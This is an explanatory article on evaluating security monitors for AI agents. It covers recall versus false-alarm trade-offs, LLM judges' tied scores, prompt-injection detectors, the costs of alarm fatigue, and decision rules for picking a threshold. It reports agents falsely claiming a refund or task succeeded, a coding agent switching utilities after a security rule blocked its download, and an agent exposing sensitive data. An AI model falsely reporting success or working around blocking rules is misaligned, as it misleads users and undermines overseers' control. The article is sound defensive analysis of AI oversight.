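Comparing monitors with a coin flip between A and B rules out some that would pass a check for dominance. For example, neither A nor B dominates a Monitor C with a recall of 72% and an FPR of 1.5%, because A catches fewer attacks and B raises more false alarms. But the coin flip catches 75% of attacks at the same FPR, so C's error rates are no reason to choose it.

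I doubt many operators will want to choose between two monitors at random. Two identical sessions could get different treatment, which is hard to explain to users, and an attacker who can keep retrying will eventually be assigned the laxer monitor. The hull is still an easy way to shorten a list of candidates.

### When many cases have the same score

Step 2 of the procedure assumes that an operator can find a threshold for any FPR. That may not be possible with an LLM judge, because it tends to give the same few round numbers as scores.

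King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, ran a coding agent in isolated containers and recorded two kinds of evidence. The first was the application's record, which consisted of the prompt, the tool descriptions and the transcript. The second was system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system's kernel to open files, start processes or contact other machines. System calls can reveal that a tool copied a password file, even if the copying doesn't appear in the transcript.

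One of their comparisons covers 1,871 sessions in which the agent used third-party tool servers. In 731 of them, a tampered server carried out its attack. The other 1,140 count as benign, although some contain a planted attack that never took effect. XGBoost and TabPFN are classifiers that work on numerical features of a session. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, for the task, and gave Qwen3-80B, an LLM judge, instructions and 14 labelled examples.

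| Detector | Recall and FPR at its own threshold | Recall at FPR ≤ 1% | Recall at FPR ≤ 5% | Recall at FPR ≤ 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 92.2% at 3.8% | 86.2% | 93.6% | 97.0% |
| TabPFN | 91.7% at 4.0% | 85.6% | 92.3% | 97.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 98.1% at 2.6% | 82.2% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Qwen3-80B, LLM judge | 73.2% at 7.3% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 73.3% |

The judge catches about five of 731 attacks when its false positive rate (FPR) is capped at 5%, although it looks usable at its own threshold, where its recall is 73.2% and its FPR is 7.3%.

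The way the judge produces its scores explains this. It returns a verdict and a confidence from 0 to 100, which King and colleagues convert into a score between 0 and 1. Their rule sets the threshold at the benign score that would use up the false-alarm budget, and flags only sessions that score strictly above it. For a budget of 5%, the threshold is the 57th highest benign score, which is 0.95. No benign session scores higher, so at least 57 are tied at 0.95. A large number of attacks are presumably tied there too, and any threshold must flag all the tied sessions or none of them.

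The judge can do better than 0.7% if the operator flags a random share of the sessions that score between its two usable thresholds. By the same straight-line reasoning as for the coin flip, its recall would then be about 51% at an FPR of 5% and about 11% at 1%. This estimate is fairer to the judge, but the judge is still far behind the trained detectors.

Ties also affect AUROC. The usual method, which Provost and Fawcett describe, counts all cases with the same score together and draws a straight line to the next point on the curve. AUROC therefore includes operating points that the judge can reach only by flagging tied cases at random.

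The curves of the three trained detectors also cross. The fine-tuned Llama has the highest recall of the three under the 5% and 10% ceilings but the lowest under the 1% ceiling. The difference at 1% is only about four points, and that ceiling allows just ten false alarms, so the order there is uncertain.

The table may not show how LLM judges compare with trained detectors in general. King and colleagues set the thresholds on the same sessions they used to measure recall, which tends to inflate recall for every detector. More importantly, the trained detectors' training data included other examples of the same kinds of attack. In the full collection of 4,047 sessions, XGBoost's AUROC fell from 0.988 to 0.850 when the researchers tested it on families of attack missing from its training data, while the judge's fell only from 0.835 to 0.810. The trained detectors' lead might therefore be much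 smaller against a new kind of attack.

An operator who wants to keep an LLM judge can try to get finer scores from it. King and colleagues compared the probabilities that the fine-tuned Llama assigned to the words "malicious" and "benign" as its verdict, rather than using its stated confidence. This gives a continuous score with few ties, but it only works if the operator has access to those probabilities. A slower alternative is to run the judge several times and average its scores.

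### Monitors that answer only yes or no

A yes-or-no monitor has a single operating point, so the operator has to adjust the other monitor's threshold to match its number of flags. King and colleagues made roughly this comparison with a Cisco scanner that flags a tool server if any of its text-matching rules fires on the server's description of its tools. The scanner caught 15.9% of the attacks at an FPR of 16.3%, about as well as flagging 16.3% of sessions at random. The three trained detectors did better on both measures, each catching at least 97% of the attacks at an FPR below 10%. The test put the scanner at a disadvantage, since 52 of the 82 malicious modifications left the tool descriptions unchanged.

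The comparison is harder when neither monitor has an adjustable threshold. If A and B both gave only yes or no, the organisation could still add or remove flags at random. Adding random flags to A until its FPR reached 2% would raise its recall to 70.3%, compared with B's 80%. Discarding half of B's flags at random would lower its FPR to 1%, but its recall would fall to 40%, compared with A's 70%. Since random changes can't make either monitor match the other, the choice depends on how much harm missed attacks and false alarms do.

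Evaluators can often recover a score from a yes-or-no monitor. For a rule-based monitor, the score can be the number of rules that fired. A vendor may also offer several sensitivity settings, each giving another operating point. This helps only if the underlying rules separate attacks from ordinary work. King and colleagues scored Falco, a tool that applies rules to system calls, by the number of its default rules that fired. At least one rule fired in every session, and the count had an AUROC of only about 0.57.

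One proposed shortcut for an operator who knows only one operating point for a monitor is to assume that logit(recall), the logarithm of recall ÷ (1 − recall), is a linear function of logit(FPR). This assumption does not always hold. XGBoost's results above give a slope of about 0.5 between the two lower ceilings and about 1.0 between the two higher ones. At an FPR of 2%, the first slope would give Monitor A a recall of about 77%, below Monitor B's 80%, while the second would give it about 83%, above B's.

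### Equal flag rates on unequal traffic

Even a comparison at the same flag rate can mislead if the two monitors ran on different sets of cases. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied "false success", in which an agent claims to have completed a task but the system state shows that it hasn't. For example, an agent might tell an airline customer that a refund has gone through when the database has no record of it. This is the agent's own failure, whether or not it intends to deceive, and involves no outside attacker.

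Advani compared a small classifier based on word frequencies with the strongest LLM judge he tested, which was Claude Sonnet 4.5 reading each customer-service session without the agent's final message.

| Share of sessions flagged | Classifier's recall | Judge's recall | Classifier's precision | Judge's precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 6% | 72% | 56% |
| 10% | 72% | 13% | 50% | 58% |
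| 20% | 89% | 25% | 31% | 55% |

The 10% row looks odd. If two detectors flag the same number of sessions from the same set, the one that catches more false successes must also have higher precision. In this row, the classifier catches over five times the share of false successes that the other detector does, but its precision is lower.

The base rates must therefore differ. The base rate equals precision × share flagged ÷ recall, which is about 7% for the classifier and about 45% for the judge. These figures fit how Advani built the two test sets. The classifier had to separate 616 false successes from 8,146 real ones across the whole collection, with part of the data held out for testing. The judge's set had roughly 95 false successes and 105 real ones.

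This disadvantages the judge on recall. When 45% of sessions are false successes, a detector that flags 5% of sessions can catch at most 11% of the false successes, even if every flag is right. The same imbalance inflates the judge's precision.

Recall and FPR don't depend on the base rate, so we can use them to estimate how the judge would perform at the classifier's flag rate of 5% and base rate of 7%. In the first row, the judge's 6% recall goes with an FPR of about 4%. Converting the other rows the same way and interpolating, we find that the judge would catch about 7% of false successes. About one in ten of its flags would be right, compared with 72% for the classifier. The classifier's recall is therefore still about seven times the judge's after this adjustment, while the judge's apparent lead in precision at the higher flag rates comes entirely from its test set.

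Because the classifier's precision is only 50% at a 10% flag rate, Advani concludes that it is suitable for choosing which sessions a person should look at, but not for acting without human review. The classifier takes about a millisecond per session, compared with about four seconds for the judge.

The classifier's lead depends on training examples from the same kind of work. When Advani trained it on airline sessions and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, its average AUROC was about 0.67, compared with 0.83 when only the tasks were new. The best judge scored 0.64 without any training. An operator with no labelled sessions of its own would have little reason to expect the sevenfold lead. A few labels may restore much of it, since 100 examples of each class from the new domain raised the AUROC of a simpler version of the classifier from 0.69 to 0.83.

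## Putting a price on false alarms and missed attacks

Comparing monitors at equal flag rates shows which one ranks sessions better, but not how many sessions are worth flagging. To decide that, the operator needs to put a price on a false alarm and on a missed attack.

Treating false alarms and missed attacks as equally bad makes little sense for agent monitors. Monitor A makes 1,029 errors a week (30 misses and 999 false alarms), while having no monitor produces only 100 misses, so an organisation that weighted the errors equally would switch A off. *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality* (Ugarov et al., 2026), a laboratory experiment on the demand for warnings, notes that people choosing a threshold currently have no guidance other than equal weights.

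### What one false alarm costs

The price of a false alarm depends mostly on what happens after a flag. The table gives a template for costing each response, using invented prices, including $1.50 a minute for a person's time. The last column shows what each response would cost per week for the 999 extra false alarms that come with switching from Monitor A to Monitor B.

| Response to a flag | What to add up | Invented price per false alarm | 999 extra false alarms |
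|---|---|---|---|
| Log entry that nobody reads | Storage | $0.001 | $1 |
| Check by a second model | Compute, plus the cost of the delay | $0.05 | $50 |
| Block, after which the agent tries another way | Extra compute ($0.10), plus the chance that the task fails (5%) × the cost of redoing it ($30) | $1.60 | $1,600 |
| Review by a person in working hours | 6 minutes of reading | $9 | $9,000 |
| Stopped session | 20 minutes to notice, restart and redo the work | $30 | $30,000 |
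| Page at night | 60 minutes of lost sleep and slower work the next day | $90 | $90,000 |

The most expensive response to a flag costs 90,000 times as much as the cheapest, so an organisation could reasonably adopt B if B's flags go to a second model but reject it if they wake someone up.

Monitors add some delay and compute to every case, flagged or not, and this overhead should be counted separately. Ramakrishnan and Balaji (2025), in *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, measured 23 milliseconds of delay for each document retrieved and 45 for each answer generated, or about 2.1% of the time GPT-4 took to respond. Better engineering can reduce overhead a lot. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, Anthropic cut the extra compute for one set of classifiers from 23% to about 1%. Overhead matters when choosing between monitors, but lowering a monitor's threshold barely changes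 it.

### Tasks lost to blocking

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, measured how many innocent tasks prompt-injection detectors would stop. AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents doing office, travel and banking work, comes with the tool calls that solve each of its 97 tasks. Liu ran those calls without any attack and without a language model, so all 339 tool outputs were certain to be benign. He then gave the outputs to fifteen detectors and counted a task as blocked if a detector flagged any of its outputs. Seven of the detectors show the range:

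| Detector | Benign outputs flagged | Tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% |
| ProtectAI v1 | 3.5% | 12.4% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 31.9% | 53.6% |
| JasperLS | 78.5% | 97.9% |

The percentages for ProtectAI v1 work out to 12 false alarms and 12 blocked tasks, so each false alarm blocked a separate task. Prompt Guard 1 raised more false alarms than ProtectAI v2 (108 compared with 102) but blocked fewer tasks (52 compared with 67), because more of its false alarms occurred in the same tasks. If the first flag stops a task, the operator should put a price on blocked tasks rather than on flags. Monitors can flag mundane outputs. For example, PIGuard gave its maximum score to a banking tool's confirmation that it had updated a password.

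Liu assumed that a flag ends the user's task, and the estimated harm from false alarms depends heavily on that assumption. *The Agent Knew* (2026) tested a gate based on the model's internal states while agents ran on AgentDojo. The gate's threshold allowed false alarms on 10% of benign calls, but over 204 episodes the agents completed 63.7% of benign tasks with or without it, though a loss of about two points is within the statistical margin. In Liu's test, a detector that flagged 10.6% of benign outputs blocked 28.9% of tasks. The gate flags tool calls and Liu's detector flags tool outputs, but much of the difference in results probably comes from whether an agent can continue after a false alarm. Anthropic says a false block sets its coding agent back by a single retry.

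Even a correct flag can stop an agent from finishing the user's task. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that, under attack, one model completed 32.0% of AgentDojo tasks with an injection detector and 69.9% with a defence that repeats the user's request. Three other models also completed fewer tasks with the detector than with that defence. If a detector drops a whole tool output, the agent loses the information it needed along with the planted instruction. The low scores therefore include tasks lost to false alarms and tasks lost to this response to real attacks. An operator could reduce both losses by removing only the suspicious passage.

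Ramakrishnan and Balaji report a false positive rate of 5.7% for their full defence, so it unnecessarily scrutinizes or filters about one in 18 legitimate retrievals. Most of these false alarms came from text that resembles instructions, such as technical documentation. If an agent retrieves ten legitimate documents per task and the errors are independent, about 44% of tasks will have at least one false alarm.

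Ramakrishnan and Balaji also found that systems with the full defence kept 94.3% of their task performance. The 5.7% loss matches the FPR, apparently by coincidence, since systems with only the first filter had a higher FPR, 8.2%, but kept 97.1% of their performance. They attribute most of the loss to longer prompts and changes in their structure, so the loss doesn't measure the harm done by false alarms. They tested older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, and newer ones may lose less performance.

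### Innocent agents that look like intruders

*When AI agents look like attackers* (Sophos, 2026) covers seven days of June 2026 telemetry from Sophos' security software on Windows machines. Coding agents doing apparently ordinary work triggered rules written to catch human intruders. Counted by machine, 56.2% of the blocking-rule hits involved access to credentials and 28.8% involved running code in suspicious ways. These are shares of the blocks, not false positive rates, because Sophos gives no total for the agent activity it observed. Sophos says the shift is not large yet.

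One of its examples shows how a single harmless task can produce a series of flags. OpenAI's Codex tried to download a Python installer from the official site using certutil, a Windows utility that attackers also use for downloads, and a rule blocked it. Codex tried several variations over the next ten minutes and then switched to another utility, which a second rule blocked. These attempts took far more time than one retry and made the agent look even more like an intruder.

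Security analysts call alarms of this kind "benign triggers", because the activity matches the rule exactly but has a legitimate purpose. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed 21 practitioners from seven security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for attacks. The 99% is one analyst's estimate of the share of his own centre's alarms that were false. Most of the false alarms were benign triggers. For example, one customer sold a product called a drop table, apparently a piece of furniture, and every sale set off an alarm because "drop table" is also a command for deleting a table from a database.

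A higher threshold won't do much about benign triggers, because the activity does match the rule. The monitor needs more context instead. The Hacker News, reporting on the Sophos data, suggests narrowing some of the rules about running code based on the agent's process, its workspace or the reputation of the download site. It suggests keeping the rules about credentials, because decrypting a browser's saved passwords is risky whoever does it. An operator who doesn't want agents to touch those passwords should count such a flag as a catch, even if the agent meant no harm. The cost of false alarms therefore depends partly on what the operator allows agents to do.

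People also have to review some alerts triggered by harmless activity. Sophos reviewed 86 cases that its managed-detection service had tagged for AI involvement over twelve months. It confirmed 34 as real attacks, while 25 involved harmless developer tools and 27 mentioned AI only incidentally.

### How false alarms weaken the response to real ones

People who receive many false alarms may start to ignore true ones, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true. A student who can't tell true alarms from false ones and responds to a quarter of them will miss about three-quarters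 of the true ones.

*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments with 256 participants in a simulated chemical plant. The alarm system always had a recall of 80% and an FPR of 40%. The researchers changed only how often faults occurred, so the alarm's precision ranged from 10% to 90%. In the first experiment, 56 students had no way to check an alarm. After some practice, students whose alarms had a precision of 10% responded to about 16% of them, while those with a precision of 70% or 90% responded to nearly all. Of the 35 students with a precision of 50% or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of their alarms.

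This probably overstates the effect for security work. The students lost two points for a wrong decision, whether they ignored a real fault or responded to a false alarm, so when 90% of alarms were false, their best policy was to ignore nearly every alarm. In the second experiment, participants could check alarms against other data, and the cry-wolf effect became much smaller. Making the checks more laborious did not restore the effect, but giving participants more work to do at the same time did affect the result. A reviewer who has the access and time to open a flagged session is in a similar position.

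*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) uses a task closer to a reviewer's job. Participants, recruited through a university's computing courses, mailing lists and IT security office, each judged 50 simulated alarms about logins from two distant cities. The analysis covers 51 people in two groups.

| | 25 of 50 alarms real | 7 of 50 alarms real |
|---|---|---|
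| Real alarms escalated, median | 83% | 86% |
| Real alarms escalated, mean | 78% | 69% |
| Escalations that were right, median | 80% | 33% |
| Mean time per alarm | 15.6 seconds | 21.4 seconds |

The difference in the share of real alarms escalated was not statistically significant, but the groups were small and the means are compatible with a real decline. The base rate alone can explain the whole drop in precision, without any loss of judgement. The first group's average scores imply that its members wrongly escalated about 28% of the false alarms. With the same error rates, precision on 7 real alarms and 43 false ones would be about 31%.

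The slower pace is a drawback. Average total time divided by the number of real alarms found was about 43 seconds in the first group and about four minutes in the second. Most of this increase comes from having fewer real alarms to find. The sessions lasted about an hour, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens after months of such work.

In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose, and those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked through faster from the start. These figures are therefore a poor estimate of how many dangerous commands a careful reviewer would stop.

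People can also respond to interruptions by turning protection off. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. Alahmadi and colleagues describe a more serious case, a major theft of credit-card data from the American retailer Target in 2013. Target's software detected the malware, but its security staff had disabled the function that could have deleted it automatically, and nobody acted on an alarm that reached the security team. It isn't clear how far previous false alarms contributed to the decision to disable automatic deletion.

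Practitioners disagree about whether false alarms are a serious problem for analysts. Alahmadi and colleagues cite a study by Kokulu and others in which practitioners did not consider them a significant issue. In Alahmadi and colleagues' own survey of 20 practitioners, 14 agreed that their tools often raise false positives and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts overwhelming and four did not. Neither study used a representative sample, and part of the disagreement may be about whether benign triggers count as false positives.

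Too many flags can reduce effective recall, the share of attacks that the monitor flags and somebody then acts on. Suppose our invented organisation's reviewers have 120 hours a week, enough to read 1,200 flags at six minutes each. They can read all 1,069 flags from Monitor A and see all 70 attacks among them. Monitor B catches 80 attacks but raises 2,078 flags. If the reviewers read 1,200 of these at random, they will see about 46 of the attacks, fewer than with Monitor A despite B's higher recall. Reading the highest-scoring flags first should help, provided attacks tend to score higher than false alarms.

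Even with enough staff to read everything, B's advantage disappears if reviewers become one-eighth less likely to act on a true flag, since 80 × 7/8 = 70. None of the experiments shows whether the drop in precision from 6.5% to 3.8% would have that effect. The $9 price of a review holds only while reviewers have time to spare. After that, each extra false alarm requires more staff or takes attention away from another flag.

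### What a catch is worth

The price of a miss is the harm that a flag would have prevented, which is usually less than all the harm the attack does. As a first estimate,

value of a catch = expected harm × chance that the flag leads to action × share of the harm that the action prevents

Suppose one attack in ten would cost our organisation $50,000 and the others would do no damage, so the expected harm per attack is $5,000. If a flag automatically blocks an upload and prevents 90% of the harm, the catch is worth $4,500. If a reviewer instead reads the flag an hour after the upload, they may only be able to replace the stolen passwords, which might prevent 20% of the harm. With an 80% chance that the reviewer acts, the catch is worth $800. The monitor that blocks uploads could therefore be worth over five times as much per catch as the one that alerts a reviewer, even if both have the same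 recall.

In March 2026, an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it, according to Srikumar and Nguyen. A flag in the first minute would have been worth much more than one after two hours, although a late flag still has some value if it stops further harm or shows how to prevent the next incident.

Felicia and colleagues measure this with an early intervention rate, the share of detected rogue sessions in which the alert comes within a set number of steps after the agent departs from its task. Their text-matching rules scored 0.23, statistically indistinguishable from random timing. Since the rules detected 86% of rogue sessions, only about 20% of all rogue sessions got an alert in that window. For an operator who needs to intervene early, 20% is a better estimate of useful recall than 86%. The right window depends on the attack.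 An alert two steps late is useless if the agent has already sent out a password, but may be soon enough if the agent is slowly copying a large database.

The harm is the hardest part to estimate. An operator can start by grading past incidents. Anthropic uses a scale from 0 to 10, where 0 is a reversible change to a local file, 7 is something like deleting rows from a production database, and 10 is irreversible harm to the whole company. A few cases near the top will dominate the average, and a small organisation may never have had one. It seems better to try both a low and a high estimate than to trust one average, and to check whether the choice of monitor changes between them.

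The response to a flag affects the price of both false alarms and missed attacks. Stopping a session prevents more harm than writing a log entry, but it also costs more when the flag is wrong. Blocking an action while letting the agent try another way is attractive because it can prevent the harm, and a false alarm costs little if the agent finds a legitimate alternative.

### Automated review and human attention

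One view is that false alarms matter much less now, because a second model can read most flags for a few cents. The opposing view is that human attention is still the limit, because a person has to decide the difficult cases.

Anthropic's experiment supports the first view, at least for routine approvals. The classifier blocked 800 dangerous commands that the testers approved, while the testers stopped only six that it allowed. Automation may also shorten the investigations people still do. Sophos, which sells security services, claims in its AI security report (2026) that reasoning models cut hours of analysts' work to minutes, but only for known attack patterns.

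The evidence for the second view is mostly testimony. In the survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, 18 of 20 practitioners agreed that automated systems could not handle detection and early analysis alone. Only two of them reported using machine-learning tools, so their agreement is weak evidence about what current models can do. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that reviewers need expertise in the field to assess some flags, for example to decide whether an agent screening bank customers made a defensible or a discriminatory judgement. Even Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

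The two views are easier to compare if we price the whole review. Suppose a second model checks each flag for $0.05 and passes 5% of the false alarms to a person, at $9 each. The average false alarm then costs $0.50 instead of $9, and 90% of that $0.50 is still human time. Monitor B's 999 extra false alarms would take about five hours of human reading a week instead of 100, though a twentyfold increase in agent traffic would bring the reading back to 100 hours. The saving also assumes that the second model doesn't dismiss real attacks, each of which would cost the organisation the full value of a catch.

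## Deciding whether the extra catches pay for the extra alarms

Once an organisation has a price for a false alarm and a value for a catch, it can calculate whether switching from Monitor A to Monitor B pays. For the average session, the switch gains

p × V × ΔTPR − (1 − p) × C × ΔFPR − K

where p is the base rate, V is the value of a catch, C is the cost of a false alarm, ΔTPR and ΔFPR are the increases in recall and FPR, and K is any added running cost per session. The first term is the chance that the session contains an attack, times the extra chance of catching it, times what the catch is worth. The second term does the same for false alarms. Correct flags take up reviewers' time too, so V should be what a catch is worth after paying for that time.

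If the running cost is small enough to ignore, the switch pays when

ΔTPR ÷ ΔFPR > [(1 − p) ÷ p] × (C ÷ V)

The left side is the trade ratio, the points of recall gained per point of FPR added. The right side is the break-even ratio. Switching from A to B raises recall by ten points and FPR by one, so the trade ratio is 10. At a base rate of 0.1%, (1 − p) ÷ p is 999. If a catch does 100 times as much good as a false alarm does harm, the break-even ratio is also about 10, and switching makes almost no difference.

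The rule is easier to use when written as the number of extra false alarms per extra catch, [(1 − p) ÷ p] × (ΔFPR ÷ ΔTPR), which is 99.9 here. At $20 per false alarm, each extra catch costs $1,998, so B is worth using only if an extra catch is worth more than that.

Only the flags that B adds matter when deciding whether to switch from A, which already gives the organisation 70 catches and 999 false alarms. B adds 1,009 flags, of which ten are attacks, or about 1%. That is about 100 false alarms per extra catch, compared with 25 per catch for B overall. Switching is worthwhile if the share of attacks among the added flags is higher than C ÷ (C + V), the probability of an attack at which flagging a session breaks even.

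### Where the rule comes from

*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) credits the rule to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, who derived it in 1954 for signal detection theory. The original formula has a separate value for each of the four outcomes. The benefit of a catch and the loss from a miss appear only as a sum, called V here. The benefit of a correct pass and the loss from a false alarm likewise appear only as a sum, called C.

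The formula gives the slope of the ROC curve at the best threshold. The slope at each point is the trade ratio for the next small reduction in the threshold. On a smooth curve, the slope keeps falling as the operator lowers the threshold, so the operator should stop when it reaches the break-even ratio. The National Academies' *Appendix D* reaches the same result by minimising the total burden of both errors. At the best threshold, among people with exactly that score, missing all the sick would do as much harm as wrongly treating all the healthy.

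Swets and colleagues use HIV blood tests to show what goes wrong when nobody does this calculation. Manufacturers set the tests' thresholds for screening donated blood, and the thresholds stayed the same when doctors began using the tests to diagnose people. The groups tested ranged from low-risk blood donors, with about 30 infections per 100,000 people, to visitors to methadone clinics, with about 45,000. If each kind of error did the same harm in both groups, the best slope would be about 3,000 for the donors and close to 1 for the clinic visitors.

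Two of the tests had almost the same accuracy but very different thresholds. One had a recall of 92% and an FPR of 5%, and the other had a recall of 95% and an FPR of 17%. Switching from the first to the second adds three points of recall and twelve points of FPR, a trade ratio of 0.25. At these rates, each extra infection found would bring about five extra false alarms among the clinic visitors and about 13,300 among the low-risk donors.

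A detector can be worth using even if it raises many false alarms for each catch. Swets and colleagues also cite an estimate that a detector of plastic explosives in luggage, with a recall of 95% and an FPR of 5%, would raise five million false alarms for each bomb it found. If checking each flagged bag cost $20, finding a bomb would cost $100 million, which might still be less than the loss of a full airliner. Even if the detector were worth the money, the queues might make it unworkable because airports have limited capacity to check bags.

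Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, applied the same reasoning to software that detects break-ins. They choose the operating point with the lowest expected cost per session,

(1 − p) × FPR + (V ÷ C) × p × (1 − recall)

measured in units of one false alarm. In their example, a missed intrusion costs 500 times as much as a false alarm, and the detector has five possible settings, similar to those of a system tested in 1998. The trade ratios in the table follow from those settings.

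| Step to the next setting | Trade ratio of the step | The step pays if intrusions are more common than |
|---|---|---|
| From no detector to 60% recall, 0.002% FPR | 30,000 | 1 in 15 million sessions |
| To 66% recall, 0.005% FPR | 2,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| To 68% recall, 0.007% FPR | 1,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| To 70% recall, 0.010% FPR | 667 | 1 in 333,000 |
| To 72% recall, 0.015% FPR | 400 | 1 in 200,000 |
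| To treating every session as an intrusion | 0.28 | 1 in 141 |

The 1998 test simulated a network at an Air Force base, with 43 attempted intrusions in 660,000 sessions, or about one in 15,000. The break-even ratio was therefore about 31, so the most sensitive of the five settings was best. Beyond that setting, the trade ratio drops from 400 to 0.28, which suggests that an even more sensitive setting might have been better if the detector had one.

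### The decision between Monitors A and B

Whether A or B is better depends on what happens after a flag, because this affects both prices. The next table uses the invented prices from the previous section. A catch is worth $4,500 if the system blocks or stops the attack in time, and $800 if a person reads the flag an hour later. For the night page, the table generously assumes that the person on call responds in time to prevent as much harm as a block would.

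| Response to a flag | Cost of 999 extra false alarms | Value of 10 extra catches | Weekly gain from choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the action and let the agent try another way | $1,600 | $45,000 | $43,400 |
| Second model, then a person if needed | $500 | $8,000 | $7,500 |
| Review by a person | $9,000 | $8,000 | −$1,000 |
| Stop the session | $30,000 | $45,000 | $15,000 |
| Page someone at night | $90,000 | $45,000 | −$45,000 |

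Monitor B is clearly better if it blocks actions, but clearly worse if it wakes someone up. When a person reads every flag, the two monitors are so close that a small error in either price would change which one is better.

These figures compare B with A at its current threshold. Before buying B, the organisation should also consider lowering A's threshold, which would give it eight of the ten extra catches for the same 999 false alarms. B would then add two catches a week, worth $9,000 if the monitor blocks actions and $1,600 if a person reads the flags later, once a second model has removed most of the false alarms. If B costs more than this to run, the organisation should keep A and lower its threshold. Over 100,000 sessions, $9,000 is nine cents a session, so an expensive model that reads every session could easily cost more than that.

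The base rate can also change the answer. If each false alarm costs $20, B pays at a base rate of 1% when a catch is worth more than $198, but at 0.01% a catch must be worth almost $20,000. If a catch is worth $4,500, B pays above a base rate of 0.044%, or about 44 attacks in 100,000 sessions. If a catch is worth $800, B pays above 0.25%.

In the earlier example, reviewers who read a sample of unflagged sessions could only narrow the base rate to between 0.07% and 0.37%. At $20 per false alarm, B therefore breaks even when a catch is worth between about $540 and $2,900, depending on the true base rate. An organisation that values a catch at $4,500 can choose B without knowing the base rate more precisely, but one that values it at $800 would need a more precise estimate first.

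V in the rule is the average value of the *extra* catches, which may differ from the average over all attacks. Ulvila and Gaffney note that one intrusion detector's curve was much better for probing and surveillance than for attempts to shut a system down, and they suggest analysing each kind of attack separately. In our example, one attack in ten would cost $50,000 and the others would do no damage. If all ten of B's extra catches are harmless attempts, B adds false alarms without preventing any more damage. The organisation should therefore calculate p × V × ΔTPR for each type of attack and add the results. This also helps when each monitor catches some attacks that the other misses.

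### Net benefit over a range of prices

Doctors face a similar problem when they decide which patients to biopsy. *Decision curve analysis* (Vickers and Elkin, 2006) proposes a method that doesn't require a full study of costs. The method starts from the threshold probability, the lowest probability of disease at which a patient would choose treatment. For a monitor, the threshold is C ÷ (C + V), the share of extra flags that must be attacks for a change to break even.

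Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, explain the threshold probability with a doctor who would do up to ten biopsies to find one serious cancer. This doctor's threshold is 10%, so missing a cancer is nine times as bad as doing an unnecessary biopsy. Net benefit is then

recall × p − FPR × (1 − p) × (C ÷ V)

Net benefit is measured in catches per case, so a net benefit of 0.07 is as good as finding seven cancers per 100 patients with no unnecessary biopsies. A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold probability, alongside the net benefit of treating everyone and of treating no one. Vickers and colleagues recommend a test if it has the highest net benefit across the range of reasonable thresholds.

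For our organisation, net benefit per week in catches looks like this:

| Value of a catch, in false alarms | Threshold probability | Flag nothing | Monitor A | Monitor B | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | **0** | −30 | −120 | −9,890 |
| 40 | 2.4% | 0 | **45** | 30 | −2,398 |
| 225 | 0.44% | 0 | 66 | **71** | −344 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0 | 70 | 80 | **90** |

If a false alarm costs $20, the organisation should run no monitor when a catch is worth less than about $285. It should choose A when a catch is worth between about $285 and $2,000, and B when it is worth between about $2,000 and $98,000. Above that, it should treat every session as an attack, which in practice probably means not using agents for the work.

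The useful thresholds to plot on the horizontal axis are probably well below 5%, because attacks on agents are rare and potentially very harmful. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, a paper on screening for opioid misuse, uses thresholds from 5% to 50%. Over that range, B would look worse than no monitor at every point, because its net benefit is positive only below 3.8%.

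Running costs can also be included, by subtracting what Vickers and colleagues call a "test harm" from net benefit. For a monitor, this harm is the running cost per case divided by V. If B costs an extra nine cents a session and a catch is worth $4,500, the harm is 0.00002 catches per session, or two catches a week.

Cost curves handle uncertainty about the base rate and the prices together. Drummond and Holte (2005), in *Cost Curves*, consider them better than ROC curves for most purposes, because they show expected cost directly. The horizontal axis is

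p × V ÷ [p × V + (1 − p) × C]

which is the share of all the possible harm that would come from missed attacks. Each operating point becomes a straight line, from its FPR on the left to its miss rate on the right. A's line runs from 1% to 30% and B's from 2% to 20%, and they cross at 0.091. The organisation should choose A to the left of the crossing and B to the right. At a base rate of 0.1%, a catch worth 225 false alarms puts it at 0.18, where B is better, and a catch worth 40 false alarms puts it at 0.04, where A is better. It doesn't need to know p and V separately, as long as it knows which side of the crossing it is on.

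### The weights inside common scores

A simpler way to compare monitors is to compute a weighted gain, ΔTPR − λ × ΔFPR, where λ is the number of points of recall needed to offset one point of FPR. If λ equals the break-even ratio, a positive gain means the change is worthwhile. From A to B, the gain is +0.09 with λ = 1, zero with λ = 10, and −0.15 with λ = 25.

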